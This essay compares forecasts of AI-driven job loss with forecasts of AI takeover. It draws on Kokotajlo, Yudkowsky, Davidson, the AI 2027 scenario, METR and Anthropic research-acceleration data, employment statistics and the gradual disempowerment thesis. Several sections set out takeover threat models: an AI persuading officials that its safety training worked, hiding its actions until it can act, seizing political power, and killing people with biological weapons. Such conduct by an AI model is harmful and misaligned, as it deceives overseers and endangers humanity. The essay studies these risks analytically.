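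The argument also assumes that AI could be dangerous without being good at manual work. A system with no robots would depend on people to repair its power stations, so it could hardly keep running if it killed them all. But S is the date when humans lose the ability to stop a takeover, and that could come while AI still needed people for manual work.

### Power before profit

Kokotajlo, who later worked at OpenAI, made the case for an early loss of control in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020), arguing that the point of no return would probably come before AI noticeably speeds up world economic growth.

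Kokotajlo's argument has the same form as the timing condition, but it adds a lag before each event. One set of AI abilities would speed up growth after some lag, and a possibly different set would cause a point of no return after its own lag. Anyone who expects the two events to happen at about the same time has to show that both the abilities and the lags are similar, and Kokotajlo gives several reasons to doubt that they are.

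Price is one reason AI could take power before it makes people economically obsolete. AI has to be cheaper than human workers to automate millions of jobs, but a single very clever system might be enough to become the power behind a political faction, even if it cost a million dollars a day to run. In another of Kokotajlo's scenarios, a human-level AGI costs 10,000 dollars for each hour of thought. No firm would use it to replace an accountant, but it is clever enough to neutralise its opponents.

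Another argument is that taking power could be faster than accelerating the world economy, which means designing products, building factories and competing with established firms. Hernán Cortés conquered Mexico in two years, and Kokotajlo suspects that politics can move faster than war. At first, an AI system might only have to persuade officials that its safety training had worked and that the researchers calling for more safeguards were paranoid. Many respected people would probably already be making the same claims. Governments in a cold war could also keep their best AI to themselves, so that military power changed hands while the civilian economy grew as usual.

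Kokotajlo cites European colonialism as a precedent. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and dominated the oceans. World economic growth did not really pick up until around 1850, so many peoples had lost control of their future a century or more before the boom. Kokotajlo says the analogy is far from perfect and that other cases might point the other way. The colonial case shows that conquest can precede rapid growth, but it is weaker evidence about jobs, because the colonisers wanted labour and took a great deal of it by force.

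He doesn't claim certainty about the order either. The point of no return might come when growth accelerates, or even years later. His main conclusion is that growth is a poor guide to how much time is left, which is easier to defend than his view about which event would probably come first.

### Yudkowsky's sudden end

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first researchers to warn of extinction from AI, holds a much stronger version of the view that extinction would come first. In a 2021 exchange with Christiano, he said his main expectation was that "growth stays at 5%/year and then everybody falls over dead in 3 ...". On this view, premise 2 fails because mass obsolescence never happens.

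Much of his case concerns regulation. Researchers could already design a vaccine in a day, he argued, so an AI that did it in an hour would change little, because the rest of the time goes to approval and production. AI that could build houses would run into the same laws that stop people from building them. Flawless machine translation would not open borders to foreign workers. He expected such barriers to keep economic growth on its usual path until an AI system became powerful enough to bypass them without permission.

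Yudkowsky also denied that gradual progress in technology implies gradual effects on the world. For example, a nuclear chain reaction dies out if each neutron produces 0.999 new ones on average and keeps growing if it produces 1.001. An AI system that could hide 95% of what it was doing would have reason to wait, while one that could hide everything might act. He thought the example of chimpanzees showed that a small change in design can open up a vast range of abilities at once. AI developers might find such a change before older, weaker AI had spread through the economy. He also expected research prototypes to be far ahead of anything on sale.

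Christiano replied that AI would pass through a stage of being about as useful as human researchers, and that people could measure its speed at that stage. At some point it would double the pace of AI research. The next doubling might take six months and the one after that three. He expected mediocre coding assistants, then slightly better ones, and much faster programming well before any catastrophe. By then the industry would have invested trillions of dollars, so no single laboratory would be likely to get far ahead of the others. He conceded that a sudden takeoff was very likely if people could not or would not use AI to speed up AI research, and then one day became willing.

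Even in Christiano's version, workers would have little time to become obsolete. If the first doubling took six months and each later one took half as long as the one before, all of them together would take a year. The two men disagreed about whether an economic boom would come before the end, but neither described a long period in which people had lost their economic value and AI was still too weak to threaten them.

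Christiano has since become more worried. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Christiano now expects very rapid progress, thinks an AI takeover is possible within 6 to 12 months, and wants developers to pause until alignment and security are much better. A takeover that soon would contradict his 2018 prediction, because it would come before world output had doubled over four years. Yudkowsky still expects superintelligence to kill everyone, as the title of his 2025 book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, shows.

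### A gap of three years

Tom Davidson tried to replace these intuitions with a quantitative model in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, a 2023 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He asked how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could automate all of them.

The model measures progress in effective compute, which is the computing power used to train an AI system multiplied by the quality of the algorithms. For the largest training run it is calculated as

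effective compute = software quality × computation per dollar × dollars spent.

Davidson's best guess was that AI able to do all cognitive tasks would need about 10,000 times (four orders of magnitude) as much effective compute as AI able to do 20% of them. In a simple calculation with only human researchers, effective compute grows by about half an order of magnitude each year, so this increase takes eight years. Modeling human investment more carefully lengthens this to about twelve years, and letting AI help with the work shortens it to five. When Davidson ran the model many times with different assumptions, the median was about three years.

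His own estimate was also three years, but he gave a 10% chance to less than about four months and another 10% to more than 20 years. He then expected superintelligence within another year, because AGI would multiply the effort going into software research more than tenfold. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* compares this progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but very steep.

These forecasts seem to count against premise 2. Davidson counted a task as "readily" automatable if automating it would be profitable and organisations could do it within a year if they made it a priority. He left out the delays that occur when they don't, so the moment when AI can do every cognitive task is closer to L than to L + D. He also thought that AI that "could permanently disempower all of humanity if it wanted to" would very likely exist by then. That puts S no later than L, so any delay in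 adoption would be too long. Even if a takeover had to wait for superintelligence, employers would have less than a year to adopt AI.

Partial job loss could come before the danger of extinction. Suppose AI could do 20% of cognitive tasks in 2030 and all of them in 2033, when it would become dangerous. If employers took two years to adopt it, they would finish automating the first 20% in 2032. That might cause enormous upheaval a year before the danger point, but most people would still be earning a living.

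Davidson's median date for AGI was 2043, which is late compared with forecasts made in 2026. But the timing condition depends on his three-year gap, which could still be right even if that date is too late.

### AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) assigns dates to a similar sequence. The scenario follows OpenBrain, an invented American company that concentrates on AI that can speed up AI research, and it has two endings. In one, the company slows down and humans stay in control. In the other, the company races against a Chinese rival, with the following results.

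| Date in the race ending | Work and the economy | AI and human control |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2026 | AI takes some jobs and creates others; the market for junior software engineers is in turmoil | AI is already speeding up OpenBrain's research |
| July 2027 | Hiring of new programmers has nearly stopped | OpenBrain announces AGI and releases a cheaper, weaker version of its best model |
| December 2027 | Output is growing rapidly | Superintelligence arrives; humans probably have their last plausible chance of control |
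| 2028 | People lose their jobs as superintelligence spreads through the economy | Officials almost always accept the AI's recommendations |
| Late 2029 | Humans realise that they are obsolete, and most live on a luxurious basic income | Robot factories spread around the world |
| Mid-2030 | Human work ends with the human population | AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons and hunts down the survivors |

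In this story, people become obsolete some months before they die but about two years after they lose control. "Obsolescence first" is therefore true as a claim about timing but false as a claim that obsolescence enables extinction. Humanity dies out even though governments share the new wealth generously and nobody starves for lack of wages.

OpenBrain's secrecy helps produce this order. In May 2027 it has not released its two most advanced models, which gives the government some time before job losses begin. By June those models have made OpenBrain's algorithmic research ten times faster. After humans have lost control, displaced workers take very well-paid jobs building factories under the AI's direction. In this scenario the AI does not need a large robot workforce to gain power, though it builds one before it kills anybody.

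A scenario can show that an order of events is coherent, but not that it is likely. The group that published it says that 2027 was its single most likely year for AGI at the time, and that its members' median dates were somewhat later. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) estimated that real progress was running at about 70–90% of the scenario's pace. By November the group had shortened its forecasts, after new estimates of how much AI was speeding up AI research. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) say they all expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They mean an AI that a company would rather keep than a team of the world's best human researchers. According to Patel, Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in the same year.

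If these forecasts are right, superintelligence is very close. Even if they are wrong about AI, superintelligence could still come before economic obsolescence, provided that offices and hospitals adopt new systems more slowly than AI laboratories do. For obsolescence to come first on the forecast schedule, most of the world's employers would have to replace their staff within about a year.

### Diffusion over decades

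Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject that schedule in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They distinguish between inventing a method, turning it into useful products and getting people to adopt them, and argue that different things limit the speed of each step. Factories took about forty years to gain much from electricity, because owners had to redesign buildings and working practices around it. The two expect AI to take decades too, especially where mistakes could kill people.

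Slow adoption on its own makes the timing condition harder to meet. If employers need 30 years to adopt AGI and an AI company needs 3 to get from AGI to superintelligence, the takeover comes 27 years too early for premise 2. Yudkowsky used slow adoption to argue for this kind of outcome. So the more reassuring half of Narayanan and Kapoor's view must be their doubt that superintelligence, as people usually imagine it, will ever exist.

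Narayanan and Kapoor argue that intelligence is not a single scale on which machines can keep climbing past us. They say people's power has always come from their tools as well as their brains, and AI is one more tool people can use. In some tasks, there may also be little room to improve on a well-trained human. They doubt that AI will greatly outperform skilled people at forecasting world events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. These limits would matter because many takeover stories, including *AI 2027*, depend on superhuman planning and politics. But a takeover might not require a large advantage in persuasion. Kokotajlo and Lifland's team wrote that the *AI 2027* story would still work if the AI were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist, because it would have many other advantages.

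If Narayanan and Kapoor are right on both counts, S may never arrive, and obsolescence could come first no matter how long it took. But they don't expect obsolescence either. They think a growing share of human work will consist of controlling AI, by specifying what it should do and checking that it has done it. People would keep their economic value, and the argument would fail at premise 1 instead of premise 2.

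Premise 2 therefore requires a future between theirs and Kokotajlo's, in which AI becomes good and cheap enough to replace most workers, employers adopt it quickly, and it then remains too weak to take over for years. Erdil and Barnett come closest to describing such a future. They expect shortages of computing power to hold back self-improving AI, but the same shortages could leave too few chips to replace most of the workforce.

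## What has come first so far: AI research and employment by late 2026

By late 2026, AI developers and outside evaluators were tracking how much work AI could do, especially in AI research, while governments and banks were tracking jobs and output. Nobody had measured when an AI system could first take over, the date premise 2 depends on most, but the figures show which of the two processes in these forecasts had gone further by then.

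### How long a task AI can finish

The best-known measure of AI ability is the time horizon, developed by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR times skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to the models. A model's time horizon is how long skilled people take to do the tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. In METR's update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year. They also reported that public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours, more than three working days, on a new set of harder tasks.

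Outside checks support the trend in METR's time horizons more than their exact lengths. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons were less stable. A systematic error in the human times could make them too long or too short by a factor of 2.3, so an estimate of 27 hours could mean a true horizon of anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours.

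The time a task takes people is also an uneven guide to how hard it is for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes and tasks taking them 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Progressing from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier for AI than progressing from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

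Most of METR's tasks have answers that a computer can check, unlike the work in most jobs. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But METR rated newer models "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Epoch AI found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to verify.

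Results from real workplaces are less impressive. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own offices, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. AI agents carry out tasks over many steps without a person directing each one. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reported that agents at OpenAI finish 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours. The same agents fail 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a finished model).

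The length of the tasks AI can handle depends heavily on how reliable it has to be. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) used data from inside OpenAI and Google to compare estimates of how long a task AI can complete with an 80% success rate. For matching models, estimates based on METR's tests were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Naam's figures for the most advanced models imply that AI could handle tasks of only about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google at this success rate. Critics have suggested that Anthropic may be far ahead of both companies, and that some of the tasks may have been impossible.

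If there is a quick test for success, an AI researcher can run an agent ten times and keep the one attempt that worked, but a payroll department can't pay its staff by trial and error. So the same model could be very useful in AI research while replacing few people elsewhere.

### AI's share of AI research

Anthropic has published the most direct figures on how much AI research is done by AI. In a September 2026 post, *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, the company estimated that its model Claude led about 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February.

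Anthropic rated AI's role on a scale from no involvement to full autonomy, and counted a task as "led" by AI if the AI did most of the work from a high-level instruction while a person only supervised. None of the work was fully autonomous, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on the post. But AI was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of it. With so much work already just below the "led" level, a modest improvement could move a lot of it above that level, which may partly explain why the share rose so fast.

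According to the same news report, Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its internal records, Claude investigated how staff and AI had done them, and a separate copy of Claude assigned the levels. The accuracy of the ratings therefore depends on how well Claude judges its own contribution.

The Decoder reported that in mid-2026 Claude wrote more than 80% of the code going into Anthropic's products, and that engineers were shipping eight times as much code a day as in 2024. By September Claude's share was over 90%, according to an October securities filing described by Infobae in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026). Daily code per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 level.

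Progress in AI itself has sped up much less than that. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR used unusual access to the company's data to estimate how fast its models were improving. Mowshowitz (2026) summarises the result in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems). Capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and AI's own research work probably accounted for most of the increase. METR found no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration from continuing.

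Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Still, the amount of code increased 45-fold while progress doubled, so code volume is a poor measure of progress. Some of the extra code may have little value, and research also needs computing power for experiments and good decisions about which ones to run.

A small experiment gives a cleaner but narrower comparison. For METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), researchers randomly assigned people to work with one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, and gave everyone eight hours to make the same training program run faster. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Because of the random assignment, this difference is unlikely to come from better researchers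 choosing the better model. But the experiment was a pilot with only one task, and the result of that task is easy to measure.

OpenAI reported a similar stage of development in *Research acceleration* (September 2026). It said it had built an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set priorities, judge which ideas to pursue and decide whether to deploy systems.

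### Jobs and output

American jobs data for November 2026 were weak, but they don't look like mass replacement by machines. Unemployment fell a tenth of a point from October to 4.0% (Rainey, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, 2026). Employers cut 6,000 jobs when economists had expected them to add 90,000, and revisions removed another 78,000 from the totals for September and October (PBS News, *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November*, 2026).

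The low unemployment rate can hide job losses, because people who stop looking for work don't count as unemployed. The labour force shrank by about 178,000 in November and by a million over the year, though retirement and lower immigration could also cause this. Pay rose by 3% over the year and prices by 3.7%, so an average hour's pay bought slightly less than before. But the largest job losses Rainey lists were in leisure and hospitality, where today's AI can do little of the work. One economist Rainey quotes called the report "awesomely strong", on the grounds that almost everybody who wanted a job had one.

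Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs from May 2023 to October 2026 that companies publicly blamed on AI, or about 5,000 a month (Lichtenberg 2026, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*). American employers lay off more than a million people in an ordinary month. Goldman also estimated that construction work tied to data centres was 319,000 jobs above its normal trend since 2022, so on the face of it, AI has created more jobs than it has destroyed.

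Lichtenberg explains why the layoff count and the construction figure are not comparable. The layoff count leaves out hiring freezes and teams that shrink as people leave, so it may miss much of AI's effect on employment. It may also be too high in places, because managers may prefer to blame AI rather than weak sales. The construction figure is an estimate of growth above trend, not a count of workers, and the jobs end when the buildings are finished. Goldman modeled the net effect, trying to capture more than announced layoffs, and estimated that as of June AI was reducing employment in affected industries by about 11,000 jobs a month.

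Announced cuts have not risen steadily either. Employers blamed AI for a record 38,579 job cuts in May, about 40% of that month's total, according to the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas. In October they blamed it for 1,265, the lowest number of the year.

About a quarter of American workplaces use AI, and more than 60% of computing and publishing firms do. Goldman finds that industries with higher adoption tend to have weaker job growth and higher unemployment. The affected work includes marketing, graphic design and customer service. In August the bank described the effects as "limited to a narrow set of industries and workers" (quoted in Wilkins, 2026, *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*). By late October, Goldman warned that the effects had spread to finance, telecoms and administrative services.

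If AI were replacing many workers, output per worker should be rising quickly. The economist Jason Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, calls the signs of higher productivity "debatable and not large" and estimates that building data centres has raised American gross domestic product (GDP) by about 0.3%, or about 0.6% with the effects of the stock market boom. This gain comes from spending on AI rather than from AI doing people's work, and it is small for such a large building programme because most of the money goes on imports.

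### Young workers in exposed occupations

National totals could hide a large effect on a small group, so economists have looked for such effects in payroll records. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford University used records from ADP, the largest American payroll company, for their 2025 paper *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* Their main sample covered several million workers each month. They ranked occupations by how much of the work AI could do and followed employment by age group from late 2022.

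Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 13% relative to the least exposed. The economists compared workers within the same firm and month, so a firm's overall decline could not by itself explain this result. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people used AI to automate tasks rather than to help with them.

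A later estimate is larger. An August 2026 study from Stanford's Digital Economy Lab estimated that employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in occupations highly exposed to AI was about 19% below its expected level (cited in Faisal, 2026, *Goldman Sachs Counts 208,000 AI-Linked Layoffs Since 2023*). If the two estimates are comparable, the gap widened by about half in a year.

The dispute over cause is mostly about timing. The decline began soon after late 2022, when few firms were making serious use of AI. Interest rates were rising sharply and technology companies were ending a pandemic hiring spree, which would have hurt young programmers even without ChatGPT. The Stanford group found that the pattern remained when they excluded technology firms. This weakens the explanation, but interest rates could also have affected AI-exposed office jobs in other industries.

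In Denmark, by contrast, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found no significant effect of chatbots on earnings or hours, and could rule out an average effect larger than 1%. For *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), they surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI about their chatbot use and linked the answers to official records. The surveys took place in 2023 and 2024, before agents could do long tasks, and an average over all ages might hide losses among beginners.

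Employers may find it easier not to hire a graduate than to dismiss a colleague, which would explain why the effects appear first among young workers in payroll data. But Goldman found that workers aged 35 and over are hurt most when technology displaces them, with job searches about five weeks longer (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*).

The payroll studies are the strongest evidence so far that AI is reducing demand for some human work, but they don't show that anybody has become economically obsolete. A 23-year-old who can't get a job as a programmer may find one in a hospital or a shop, and this would still count toward the 13% figure as a loss in the exposed occupation.

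### Forecasts of different milestones

Expert forecasts seem to disagree by about twenty years, partly because people are forecasting different things. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, said in November 2026 that what he calls minimal AGI had a 65% chance of arriving before 2028, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting events) about their timelines. OpenAI has set a target for its own research.

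| Who | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Legg | AI that can do the cognitive tasks a typical person can do | Over 50% likely before 2028, with a provisional estimate of 65% |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | AI that beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2050, if it happens this century |
| The Institute's superforecasters | The same | Median 2047, if it happens this century |
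| OpenAI | An automated AI researcher working under human supervision | Target of March 2028 |

Legg compares AI with a typical person, while the Institute compares it with someone better than nine in ten members of a profession. The Institute also requires AI to succeed in every such occupation, so one exception, such as diplomacy or child psychology, would delay the date even if AI had taken over all the rest. Someone could therefore consistently expect minimal AGI in 2027 and the Institute's milestone in 2047.

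The poll's age also matters because the Institute surveyed its panel in April and May, before METR's autumn findings and before Claude led a quarter of Anthropic's research.

None of these four dates is a forecast of obsolescence or takeover. Employers could replace most office workers long before AI beat the best professionals in every field, because an average worker is easier to match and employers consider price as well as quality. But most people could keep earning a living after AI reached the Institute's milestone, because the milestone excludes work that is mainly physical.

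OpenAI's 2028 target and the Institute's 2047 date come from different groups with different views of how fast AI is improving, so the gap between them doesn't show that automated research will arrive two decades before mass unemployment. A researcher who expects full automation of AI research in 2028 would probably expect ordinary office work to be automated much sooner than 2047. To learn whether obsolescence or the point of no return would come first, we would need the same people to forecast both.

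### Reverse order or slow adoption

Automation of AI research has advanced further than measured job loss. In six months, Claude went from leading almost none of Anthropic's research to leading a quarter of it, while monthly layoffs blamed on AI fell and unemployment stayed near 4%. This roughly fits the views of Karnofsky and Kokotajlo, who both thought AI could transform science or seize power before it made most people unemployable.

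An ordinary delay in adoption would look much the same in 2026, since AI companies can adopt a new model long before most employers. Factories were similarly slow to adopt electricity, as Rinehart (2026) told a Senate committee. AI companies also have more reason to pay for a new model. According to Udinmwen, some AI researchers spend as much as $23,000 a day on coding agents, and no insurance company would pay that to replace a clerk.

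Goldman expects such a delay to end, though it thinks the present market, with little hiring and little firing, will last one more year. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* that the bank forecasts AI could displace that share of workers, and finds that companies have usually waited for recessions to lay off workers replaced by automation. Sceptics quoted in Lichtenberg (2026), *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026*, argue that bosses keep workers for reasons that have little to do with output. Even if Goldman is right, ten in 11 workers would keep their jobs, which is far from obsolescence.

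Both explanations can be true. Slow adoption may explain why job losses are small now, but premise 2 still fails if takeover-capable AI arrives before most employers catch up. Neither the employment figures nor Anthropic's research figures can show how far away such AI is. An AI system that does a quarter of a company's research under supervision may still be far from able to overpower anyone.

AI companies' own payrolls are among the most useful evidence for telling an ordinary delay from the reverse order, because these companies face hardly any delay in adopting their models. If they stopped hiring researchers and engineers while their research sped up, that would suggest AI can replace skilled workers and other employers are just late. If they kept hiring as fast as before, today's AI would look more like a tool that makes each researcher more productive.

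New companies would also be informative, because a start-up has no staff to dismiss and no old procedures to redesign. If AI could already do most office work cheaply, new insurers and accounting firms with very few employees should be taking customers from established ones. If new firms still needed about as many people as old ones, the obstacle would be the limits of AI's abilities rather than managers' slowness to adopt it.

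The next recession will test Goldman's view, because employers normally rehire when demand returns. If output recovered but jobs in AI-exposed occupations didn't, it would look as though job losses from AI had only been delayed in the quiet labor market of 2026. If hiring recovered normally, that would suggest AI could not yet replace most of those workers.

These tests concern jobs, but the answer also depends on whether automated research keeps accelerating. The speedup, which METR estimates at a doubling, could stall if experiments run short of computing power, as Erdil and Barnett expect, and that would give ordinary employers time to catch up. It could also reach five or ten times as AI takes over choosing experiments as well as coding. If that happened while most workplaces still used AI only for small tasks, extinction before economic obsolescence would be much more likely, and low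 unemployment would not be evidence that superintelligence was far away.

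## How losing work could mean losing power

If obsolescence comes first, people will still have votes, legal rights and perhaps a state rich enough to support them when it happens. According to premise 3, they would lose power anyway, whatever the state paid them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) makes the fullest case for this.

### Why institutions serve people

A person in a rich country can buy coffee almost anywhere. Farmers, shippers and baristas supply it because they get paid, and the customer can pay because they get paid for other work. Kulveit and colleagues use this example to explain why economies and governments mostly give people things they want. One reason is that people deliberately influence them by voting, striking, boycotting and choosing what to buy. Another is that institutions can't run without people, so they have to keep them reasonably healthy,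 skilled and willing. For example, a government that impoverished its taxpayers would collect less tax.

Kulveit and colleagues think this unintended influence may matter more than voting, and that people underrate it because nobody has ever lived without it. They draw on Charles Tilly, who argued that states became more responsive as they came to rely on citizens for labour, taxes and military service. Governments built schools when they needed educated workers and extended political rights when they needed motivated soldiers. On this account, South Korea and Taiwan became democracies partly because their autocratic rulers had to invest in education and the rule of law.

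However, being needed for their work has never guaranteed people a say in government. Mowshowitz points out in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* that dictators have often controlled a country by force while depending on its people. They had to keep enough subjects alive and productive and avoid provoking a revolt, but could otherwise treat them terribly. History therefore supports a limited version of the claim, that dependence on workers tends to restrain rulers a little and has helped to produce democracy in favourable conditions.

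### From the firm to the army

The change would begin in companies. A firm can copy an AI system for the price of more computing power, while an employee takes years to train. Employers also have to follow minimum wage and safety rules and pay social security contributions for human staff, but not for software. A manager who kept people on out of loyalty would lose customers to rivals who didn't. Competition also pushes firms to let AI systems make decisions, since waiting for managers to approve every purchase slows a company down. Firms may also stop training people for a job well before it disappears, because they expect it to.

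Losing their wages would then weaken people as customers. Kulveit and colleagues put consumer spending at about 70% of American GDP and pay at about 60%, and most households can spend only because they work. If nothing replaced their pay, companies would have less reason to make things for them and more reason to serve other companies, the state and whoever owned the machines. People could no longer put pressure on employers by striking, because employers would not need their labor, and boycotts would have little effect because the people boycotting would have little to spend.

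The lost wages would go to the owners of computers, land and shares, and some households own plenty of these. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) explains that this would still increase inequality, because labour is naturally spread out (nobody can accumulate brains), while capital is concentrated and ownership of AI even more so.

Governments now raise much of their revenue from people's work. As AI systems produced more of the output, more revenue would come from AI companies' profits, and governments would gain less financially from schools, health care and other spending that makes citizens productive. Rivalry between countries would push governments to replace people with AI, as competition pushes firms to, because a state that insisted on human officials and officers might be poorer and weaker than one that didn't.

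Automation could also replace police officers and soldiers. Rulers today can't harm the population too badly, because the security forces come from that population and can refuse orders, stand aside during a revolt or overthrow the government themselves. Automated forces would have no relatives in the crowd, and automated surveillance could identify the organisers of a protest before it began. Kulveit and colleagues regard revolt as a last resort whose possibility has kept governments responsive, and automating the security forces would remove that possibility.

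The steps don't matter equally. A government that got most of its money from AI companies would still have to worry about a mutiny if it relied on human soldiers. Automating its forces would remove that worry, even if citizens still paid most of its taxes. Mowshowitz doubts that the link between taxation and representation is crucial and puts more weight on people's ability to rebel or withhold their work. On that view, replacing soldiers would be a more serious warning sign than a change in who pays tax.

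### What oil states show

Some governments, which political scientists call rentier states, already live largely on money that their citizens' work doesn't produce. In a 1970 essay on Iran, Hossein Mahdavy defined them by the large payments they receive from abroad, mainly for oil, and observed that a government that doesn't need to tax its people is more independent of them and better able to bribe or coerce its opponents. According to Smith and Waldner's *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, later scholars compressed this into the slogan "no representation without taxation".

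Drago and Laine (2025) build on this comparison in *The Intelligence Curse*. They expect governments and companies that depend on AI profits to have as little reason to invest in people as an oil dictator has for building schools. To gauge whether this is happening, they compare where governments get their revenue. In 2022, corporate taxes made up 11.5% of government revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Oil provides about 30% of state revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia, and mining provides about a third in the Democratic Republic of Congo. Drago and Laine write that the curse is taking hold when other countries' budgets start to look like these.

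But Norway and Congo score almost the same on this measure. Norway has one of the world's highest standards of living and a state fund worth more than $300,000 per person, while almost three-quarters of Congolese people live on less than $2.15 a day. The source of a government's money can't by itself explain that difference. Drago and Laine's explanation is that Norway had a strong democracy and a capable civil service before it found oil. They cite Masi and Ricciuti, who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that countries that were already relatively democratic did not.

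Larger studies disagree about whether oil has any general effect on democracy. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2008), Haber and Menaldo tracked changes within countries over time, rather than only comparing oil states with others, and found that dependence on oil and minerals was not associated with damage to democracy. *The big oil change* (2014) revisits their data, which go back to 1800. It concludes that they may be right about the period before the 1970s, but that oil wealth has clearly hindered transitions to democracy since about 1980, after governments in developing countries gained control of the profits. Smith and Waldner think even this recent effect is largely confined to the monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula. Indonesia and Mexico became democracies at the end of the last century despite being major oil producers, and oil may even have helped some new democracies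 to last.

The timing matters for the comparison with AI because private companies own most of the leading AI systems. If the damage comes from a government's direct control of the money, then AI profits today look more like oil profits before the 1970s than like Saudi oil profits now. A government would have to tax AI companies to get its share, and those companies might gain the bargaining power that ordinary taxpayers had lost.

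A common objection to the comparison is that some oil states treat their citizens well. *From Rents to Welfare* (Eibl and Hertog, 2023) investigates why. Between 1995 and 2014, Oman and Equatorial Guinea each earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources, and each had kept the same autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per 1,000 live births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109.

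Eibl and Hertog trace Oman's generosity to an organised movement that wanted to overthrow the regime. Repression alone could have escalated the conflict or led the security forces to defect, so the rulers also used oil money to reduce the movement's support. The same pattern appears across oil states. In the fifteen years after such a threat began, secondary school enrolment was 15 percentage points higher in those that faced one than in those that didn't. Separatist revolts had no such effect. Welfare programmes also tend to last, partly because cutting them gives opponents something to rally around.

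Oman's people got schools and clinics because they could threaten the state, so Oman is a poor counterexample to premise 3. Drago and Laine expect AI surveillance and cheap autonomous drones to remove that threat, and they add that a regime can always return to repression later. Norway is a better counterexample, because its voters share the oil money without having to threaten the state. It gives some reason to hope that a country with strong institutions could keep them after AGI. But Norway still needs its people as nurses, soldiers and taxpayers, so it does not show how a state would behave if it needed nobody.

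### Redistribution and dependence

There could be enough money to support everyone even if AI displaced workers. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) models an economy in which AI replaces some workers and makes others more productive. Because total output rises, taxes on the more productive workers can pay for subsidies that leave both groups better off than before. If AI replaced nearly everyone, the taxes would have to fall on owners instead, but there would be even more to share.

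Kulveit and colleagues object that redistribution shifts the burden from the economy to the state. Governments now depend on taxpayers, which gives people economic influence over the state. A government that taxed AI profits and paid everybody an income would depend on AI companies instead, and people would lose that influence while depending on the government for their income. Today, a nurse who loses her job for joining a protest can look for another job. In a country where nobody could earn a living, a protester whose payments stopped could not replace them by working.

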